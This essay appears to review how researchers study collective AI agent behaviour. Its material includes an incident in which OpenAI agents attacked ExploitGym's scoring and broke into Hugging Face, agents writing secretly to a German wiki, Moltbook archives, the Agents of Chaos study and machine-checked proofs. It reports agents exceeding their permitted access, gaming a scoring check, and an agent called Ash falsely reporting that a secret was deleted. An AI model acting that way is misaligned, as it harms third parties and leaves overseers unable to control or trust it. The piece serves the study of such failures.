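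The transcripts also show how the group learned things that no agent could have learned alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't study how that answer is scored. Coordinators asked agents that were low on computing budget to run experiments that might ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn from the results. One reluctant volunteer reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

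The group's rules sometimes restrained its members. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed, although the group was already using a computer it had broken into. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

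The private reasoning was most useful for finding out what the agents were trying to achieve. An analysis agent labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and it could assign more than one motive to each.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
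| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to inspect these labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Other passages leave little doubt that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

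Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the answers, so they didn't simply submit them. OpenAI's version had no such check, which means much of the group's effort was based on a mistake. Someone who saw only the attack would struggle to explain why agents that already had the answers kept working for days.

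### What the transcripts left open

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, or why some agents expected to find parts of the ExploitGym system at Hugging Face. They also found it hard to judge how much coordination had helped, since the agents never found a general way past the scoring during the period studied. The scope agreed with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

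The investigators relied mainly on the agents' written reasoning and the traces the agents left in shared systems, two of the six channels that Najarro and colleagues list. Settling questions of cause would have required experiments, but about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators couldn't question the agents, look inside the model, or delete a message and rerun the episode to see whether the attack still happened.

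Outside readers can check even less, because OpenAI limited the published account to thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and the other passages of reasoning are paraphrases.

People also didn't get enough warning from the agents' messages to prevent the attack. By June 26, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in an earlier set of tests. On July 4, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, and approved new experiments on July 7. Four days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff evidently didn't expect the break-in, whatever they had read by then.

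### A wiki without the private reasoning

Another group of agents left its messages in public. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues described them on September 4, 2026, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had to answer a series of questions by searching the web within a time limit. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but in May and June they left about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. They used the wiki to ask for answers and pool their results.

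Von Arx and colleagues published a searchable copy of these posts that anyone can inspect. The wiki kept earlier versions of most pages, so they could restore text that an administrator had deleted. But they had none of the agents' private reasoning, and they present their account as a best guess. They don't know whether the agents were in training or in a test.

The agents' motives are also unresolved. An agent that posts an answer may be trying to help the others, hoping for answers in return, or applying a habit of collaboration learned in training, and the post could look the same in each case. The last possibility is realistic, because a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

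Von Arx and colleagues also inferred OpenAI's response. They believe the company discovered the posts and intervened, because internet addresses linked to it first visited the wiki on June 21 and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day.

They also had no good way to estimate how much they were missing. Wijk and colleagues had two records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts, and could check one against the other. Researchers with only one record have to look for more. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used. Fortune (2026) reports that some of this activity fell outside the period the original account covered.

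### Moltbook and the people behind the posts

A much larger public record comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains about 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments from the site's first 78 days. The program that collected them only read the site.

Much of the archive is promotion and repetition. Keyword searches flagged 64% of posts as related to cryptocurrency, and 14% of posts were duplicates, meaning the same agent had used the same title more than once. Two communities for creating digital tokens supplied 19% of all posts. The archive contains much less conversation. About 176,000 agents posted, but only about 19,000 commented, and 1,774 pairs of agents commented on each other's posts.

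The figures on conversation are unreliable because the archive is missing most of the comments, and a missing reply can make a two-way exchange look one-sided. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) cites Moltbook's own total of 14.3 million comments by late March, so the archive holds less than a tenth of them. Gautam and colleagues estimate that on the busiest day their program also collected fewer than a tenth of the posts.

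It is also hard to tell how much of this behaviour comes from people. Gautam and colleagues describe Moltbook as a site where only agents write. But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* states that the site doesn't restrict human participation, and Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people seemed to be posing as AI. Posts appear at a fairly even rate through the day and night, which suggests programs sent most of them. Gautam and colleagues attribute a slight daytime rise to the hours when people start their agents.

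Real agents also follow human instructions. According to *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), Moltbook's agents have permanent prompts that set their personality, interests and style. If a thousand agents promote the same token, they may have influenced each other, their owners may each have asked for it, or one owner may control them all. Data on which agents follow which might help separate these explanations, but Gautam and colleagues have withheld it for now because clusters in the data could reveal who deployed groups of agents.

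The same problem affects the claim that Moltbook's agents regulate each other. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* cites a study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), in which posts with potentially risky instructions drew significantly more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did. The agents could have developed a norm against such instructions together, or each might have written the same reply after seeing only that post, because developers train models to object to risky instructions. To tell the difference, researchers would have to show the post to single agents with and without a history on the site, which outsiders can't do properly without the agents' prompts.

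### Six agents whose conversations people recorded

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this uncertainty by studying only six agents and publishing the full log of their conversations on Discord, a chat service. The agents also had email accounts, memory files and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases of failure, including agents obeying strangers, leaking private data and passing unsafe practices to each other. It was designed to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't estimate their frequency.

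Najarro and colleagues present both Moltbook and *Agents of Chaos* as examples of collective behaviour that emerges through interaction between agents. But in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues state that people initiated most of the actions and provided most of the high-level direction. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, perhaps partly because the scheduling software often failed. Much of the behaviour came from interaction with researchers who were looking for problems.

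One case shows how much a reader of Moltbook could miss. A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and later pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. It wiped its own email setup after the researcher twice approved the idea, then claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The log shows that one person had pressed Ash to delete the email and that the owner had told it to write the post. Without the log, someone reading the two agents' posts might conclude that agents on Moltbook had developed principles and begun policing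 each other.

The owner found out that the secret still existed by looking in the mailbox. Reading more of Ash's messages wouldn't have shown this, because Ash had reported success.

### Checking the product instead of the process

People can sometimes check a mathematical result completely without knowing how anyone reached it. In September 2026, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported on a proof that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found in 88 hours. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by showing that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The group was over eight times as large as the one that had used the ExploitGym message board. But a computer could check the proof, so nobody had to reconstruct the group's discussions to know that it was right.

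In a computer-checkable proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checking program accepts the proof only if every step is valid, regardless of who wrote it or how many false starts came first. People still have to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant to solve, but this takes much less effort than reading the work of 10,000 agents.

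ExploitGym also checked an end product, a short piece of data that an agent could supposedly get only by breaking into its target. The agents found another way to work out the data, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted their answer. The data was valuable only as evidence of a break-in, so a correct answer obtained another way was worthless. Mathematicians, by contrast, wanted the valid proof itself, however the agents found it.

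Checking the product also gives no information about side effects. A proof would be just as valid if the agents had attacked another company while working on it. Most of the work people give to agents has no check as strict as the one for proofs. Software tests catch many errors but usually can't show that none remain, and no program can establish that a negotiation was fair.

Even the Navier–Stokes proof has left a dispute about how it was found. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is valid either way, so settling who deserves the credit would require records of what OpenAI's researchers and agents had seen before they found it, rather than another check of the proof.
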